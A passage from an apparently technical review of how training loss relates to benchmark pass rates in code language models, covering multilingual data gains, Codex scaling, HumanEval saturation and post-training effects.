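Adding data in a second language gave better results than a second pass over the target language's data in 37 of the 42 comparisons. The target was Python in all five exceptions, and Python did better only when the second language was Java. The model trained on Python and Rust did 3.9% better on Rust than the model trained on two passes of Rust, but 2.7% worse on Python than the model trained on two passes of Python.

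The gains for Java are several times larger than the others and should be treated with caution. All six Java gains depend on the same repeated-data run, so one poor run would inflate them all. The Java losses in this experiment, from 0.72 to 0.90, are also far above the irreducible loss of 0.397 that Yang and colleagues fitted for Java, while most other languages ended close to their fitted values. For the remaining languages apart from Python, the gains are between 1 and 6%, apparently from one run per combination.

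These results are hard to reconcile with the effective-data formula, under which a second pass over the same text is worth about 97% as much as new text. If that held for code, JavaScript would have to be worth about as much to a Rust model as new Rust code. Repeated code may lose value faster than repeated English, which would fit with how repetitive code is.

Another possible explanation is that the second language was not independent of the first. Yang and colleagues' corpus pairs Python programs with counterparts in the other languages, so the training data for Go and Python may include many of the same programs. The second language would then repeat those programs in different text, and a model would gain less from memorising exact text. Unrelated code in the second language might help less, or it might help more by adding new programs. Training on such code would distinguish these explanations.

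## Whether lower loss means better programs

Most differences in loss between code models are small. The best of Luo and colleagues' three test models had a loss only 1.2% lower than the model trained by the English rule, and training on a second programming language usually lowered the loss by 1 to 6%. But one wrong token can break a program, so a small fall in loss can greatly increase the share of working programs or not increase it at all.

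### From tokens to whole functions

Suppose a function has 100 tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability p, and any wrong token makes the function fail. If mistakes at different positions are independent, the function works with probability p¹⁰⁰. For a function of n tokens and a loss per token of L = −ln p, this becomes

$$P = p^{\,n} = e^{-nL}.$$

| Success rate per token | Loss per token | Share of 100-token functions that work |
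|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.0408 | 1.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.0202 | 13.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 90.5% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 99.0% |

For a 100-token function, raising the probability of each correct token from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.010 and adds 23 percentage points to the share of working functions. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by slightly less but adds 54 points. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 also cuts per-token errors tenfold, but it adds only 8.5 points because few failures are left. The share of working functions follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. It responds most to a given percentage cut in loss when nL, the program length times the per-token loss, equals 1, which is a pass rate of about 37%. Longer programs reach that point at a lower loss. At 0.99 per token, a 500-token program works less than 1% of the time.

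The independence assumption is unrealistic because a model that gets the task wrong gets many tokens wrong at once, so errors cluster in some functions and leave others intact. Many positions also have several acceptable tokens. Putting Luo and colleagues' best loss of 0.254 into the formula gives a 100-token function a chance of about one in 100 billion, yet models with similar losses routinely write working functions. Much of their loss must come from choices such as variable names, which rarely affect whether a program works. Developers also usually sample at a low temperature, which makes a model pick its most likely tokens more often.

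The same kind of multiplication appears across whole steps of a program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on artificial problems that chain simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

### How Codex's loss and pass rate changed with size

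Codex was OpenAI's first large code model. Chen and colleagues took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters, which had been pretrained on general text, and trained them further on 100 billion tokens of Python from GitHub. The loss on held-out Python followed a power law in model size:

$$L = \left(\frac{N}{5.92\times10^{7}}\right)^{-0.13}.$$

Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.91. To test whether generated code worked, the team wrote the 164 problems in HumanEval by hand, because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. The table lists the pass rate for each model size and the loss calculated from the fitted law.

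| Parameters | Loss from the fitted law | Solved with one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.23 | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 0.95 | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 0.81 | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 0.73 | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.61 | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 0.50 | 28.8% | 72.3% |

As the models grew, each doubling in size lowered the loss by less but raised the pass rate by more. Between 12 and 85 million parameters, a doubling lowered the loss by about 0.10 and raised the one-attempt pass rate by 2.2 points. Between 679 million and 12 billion, it lowered the loss by 0.055 and raised the pass rate by 3.0 points. Chen and colleagues describe the pass rate as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of model size, and these models were all on the lower half of that curve.

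From 300 million parameters upwards, the pass rate is very close to e^(−2.5L), where L is the loss. This is the formula from the 100-token calculation, with 2.5 in place of 100. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the loss was measured on ordinary Python files and the pass rate on short exercises. A benchmark also mixes easy and hard problems, which makes its curve more gradual than that of any single problem. For example, the 12-billion-parameter model succeeded in 90% of attempts at an exercise that involved adding 1 to each number in a list, but in 0.5% of attempts at one that involved reversing a simple text scrambling.

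Newer studies fit the pass rate directly to the resources used in training. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained decoder-only models of up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture that was 15% code. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they write the score Q, a share between 0 and 1, as

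$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula P = e^(−nL) would produce this law if the loss followed a power law with no floor, though Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted and offer no explanation of why it should hold. They fitted it to the cheaper runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 1.5 points on LBPP, a newer set of programming problems. Predicting the loss first and the score from it gave errors about three times as large across their benchmarks, because the mistakes of the two steps compound.

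To cover other ratios of tokens to parameters, they replace the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, which is the Chinchilla formula without its irreducible loss. The balance condition therefore still applies, but its constants are fitted to the benchmark. As a result, the best model size for passing tests can differ from the best size for low loss, much as Roberts and colleagues found when measuring loss on separate skills.

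### Linear or logarithmic?

Comparing models from different developers requires a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Xuyang and colleagues used bits per character, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of characters in the text. A loss of 0.25 nats per token is 0.36 bits per token, or 0.12 bits per character if tokens average three characters. The models they compared ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and included the Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder and CodeLlama families.

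An earlier study, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), had found that scores rise linearly as bits per character fall, with correlations between −0.9 and −1 on each coding benchmark, all of which tested Python completion. When Xuyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer code models, they saw no clear relation. Some of these models had been trained on question-and-answer data that raised their scores, while others failed because of formatting. StarCoder2-3B, for example, left 136 answers empty on one benchmark.

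Xuyang and colleagues therefore briefly trained every model further on 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' formats, chosen to teach layout without adding knowledge. This reduced StarCoder2's empty answers to one. They then combined results from tests of writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages into one score. The logarithm of this score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956 on both public code and a company's private code.

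Xuyang and colleagues call the relation logarithmic, meaning that the score rises exponentially as the loss falls. Each equal cut in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so the same cut adds more points for a model that already scores well. The curve again has the shape of e^(−nL), and it can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%. An exponential looks straight over a narrow range of losses, which they think is why the earlier study found a linear relation.

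The evidence for the logarithmic form is moderately good. Its typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable if, as seems likely, the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second an error in the score itself. The fit was clearly worse on single tasks, especially code repair, which had few and difficult test cases, and it was worse on SQL than on Python. The relation was hard to find at all on McEval, a benchmark covering many languages. Some Qwen models produced long stretches of repeated or meaningless text there and scored in single digits, and the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder beat the 8-billion one because of its C and C++ results. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that measuring bits per character can't yet replace running the tests.

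### When a lower loss does not help

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token function has 80 tokens that any model predicts with near certainty, 15 that are free choices, such as names, and 5 that determine whether the function works. The table compares two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each name in the original | 0.50 | 0.55 |
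| Probability of each deciding token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Loss per token | 0.115 | 0.108 |
| Chance that the function works | 33% | 17% |

Model B has the lower loss because it is better at guessing the names the original programmer chose, yet it writes half as many working functions as Model A. Real differences are probably less extreme when one team trains both models on the same data, since a model that improves at one kind of token usually improves at the others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss tracks ability well across changes in model size, design and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stays the same.

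Changing the data weakens the link between loss and performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On the other 28, scores were noisy, stayed flat, rose suddenly or fell. On a question-answering task, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether the validation data was ordinary web text or text in 100 programming languages. None of the 46 tasks involved writing an answer, however, so these results are only indirect evidence about generating code. Lin and Xie's code search and clone detection scores also rose with scale but did not closely follow the loss.

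Krajewski and colleagues trained 44 models on web text alone. As the models grew, they improved at general questions but stayed at chance level on code and mathematics. PolyCoder's results also depended on the measure. Xu and colleagues report that it reached a lower perplexity than Codex on C, but HumanEval tests Python, and PolyCoder was trained on only 16 gigabytes of Python, compared with 159 for Codex.

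A model that predicts existing code well also predicts its faults. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs in the code before a problem, Codex wrote worse solutions than it could without them, even when told to write correct code. The gap widened with model size. A larger model is better at continuing text in the style it was given, which lowers the loss on real files but is unhelpful to a programmer whose file contains a bug.

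### Measures based on matching text

Edit distance and BLEU compare a model's program with one reference solution, so they penalise correct programs that are written differently, as happened with Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt's C fragment. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's answers to four random HumanEval problems and found that those of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones, because changing a single comparison sign can break a function while leaving almost all of its text unchanged. Small differences in BLEU or edit distance between a small and a large model, as in the CodeTrans and OCaml results, are therefore weak evidence about which model writes better code.

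Tests measure what programmers care about, but they also bias which programs get evaluated. For decompilers, Dramko and colleagues note that tests require code that compiles, and a single function taken from a larger program often can't compile without the definitions it depends on. The functions that remain tend to be simple, so scores on the benchmark approach the maximum sooner.

### Empty and full benchmarks

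At the bottom of an S-shaped curve, every model scores near zero, which hides progress until the score appears to jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the long dispute over whether such jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the 100-token calculation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), a reply to those who doubt the jumps, argues that smoother measures can also be misleading. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, the probability of the correct option can rise without the model getting better at telling it from the wrong ones.

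van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to measure progress below the threshold. They gave models part of a worked solution and varied how much of it they revealed. On school mathematics problems, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored close to zero without help, but with half the words of the solution visible, nearly all of them scored above 7%, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the researchers predicted the unaided score of one trained with 10²³, which was 25.9%, to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the unaided scores was 13 points too low. They tested mathematics and general knowledge, not code, but program tests have the same all-or-nothing scoring.

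Older code benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish well between the strongest models. In 2021, the best version of Codex, which had some extra training, solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems at the first attempt. By late 2026 the strongest models solve nearly all of them, and scores on the harder benchmarks written to replace HumanEval are also nearing the maximum. Developers increasingly compare models on long tasks in real software projects instead. HumanEval's problems have also been public for five years, so newer models may have trained on copies of the answers.

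When models already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, a flat score curve is poor evidence that larger models or more data have stopped helping. A rise from 95% to 97% removes 40% of the failures, but on HumanEval it amounts to about three problems, too few to separate a real gain from chance. Some benchmarks also contain ambiguous or wrongly marked problems, which put the highest possible score below 100%.

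Counting failures avoids part of this difficulty. When the pass rate Q is close to 1, −ln Q almost equals 1 − Q, the share of failed problems, so Krajewski and colleagues' law implies that each doubling of computation removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. Returns then diminish in the same way as the reducible part of the loss, without suddenly stopping. A harder test helps more because it leaves more room to show improvement. The errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply that their largest models solved roughly a third of HumanEval but only about a ninth of LBPP.

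Claims of a ceiling can also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a similar law with an added floor to school mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the fitted floor was about 2, which implies that no amount of computation would raise the pass rate above 14%. With 100 attempts, the floor was practically zero. The larger model in van Adrichem and colleagues' study had already reached 25.9% on the same benchmark with a different training recipe, so the 14% limit was not general.

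### Gains that don't come from scale

Scores on code benchmarks also depend on what developers do after pretraining. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct, self-contained functions with descriptions, taken from about 10,000 contest problems and 40,000 functions traced in open-source projects. They first discarded any problem that Codex couldn't solve in 100 attempts. This stage used fewer than 10 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the previous stage. It raised the 12-billion-parameter model's one-attempt pass rate from 28.8% to 37.7%, about the gain expected from three doublings in size, based on the trend among the larger Codex models.

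The choice of training data had a similar effect at the earlier stage. GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on mixed text with 8% GitHub code, did about as well on HumanEval as the 85-million-parameter Codex model. Starting Codex from a model pretrained on general text sped up training but did not improve the final result. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because the Python dataset was so large, whereas pretraining helps most when the fine-tuning set is small.

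Sampling more attempts is a third source of gains and requires no additional training. Given 100 attempts, the further-trained model produced at least one working solution to 77.5% of the problems. A user without tests can't tell which attempts work, but choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their scaling laws for pass rates to models straight out of pretraining, and they caution that later stages such as instruction tuning can change the curves. The top scores of late 2026 come from models that have been through such stages, so we can't tell from the rise in those scores how much pretraining on more code, or with more parameters, contributed.
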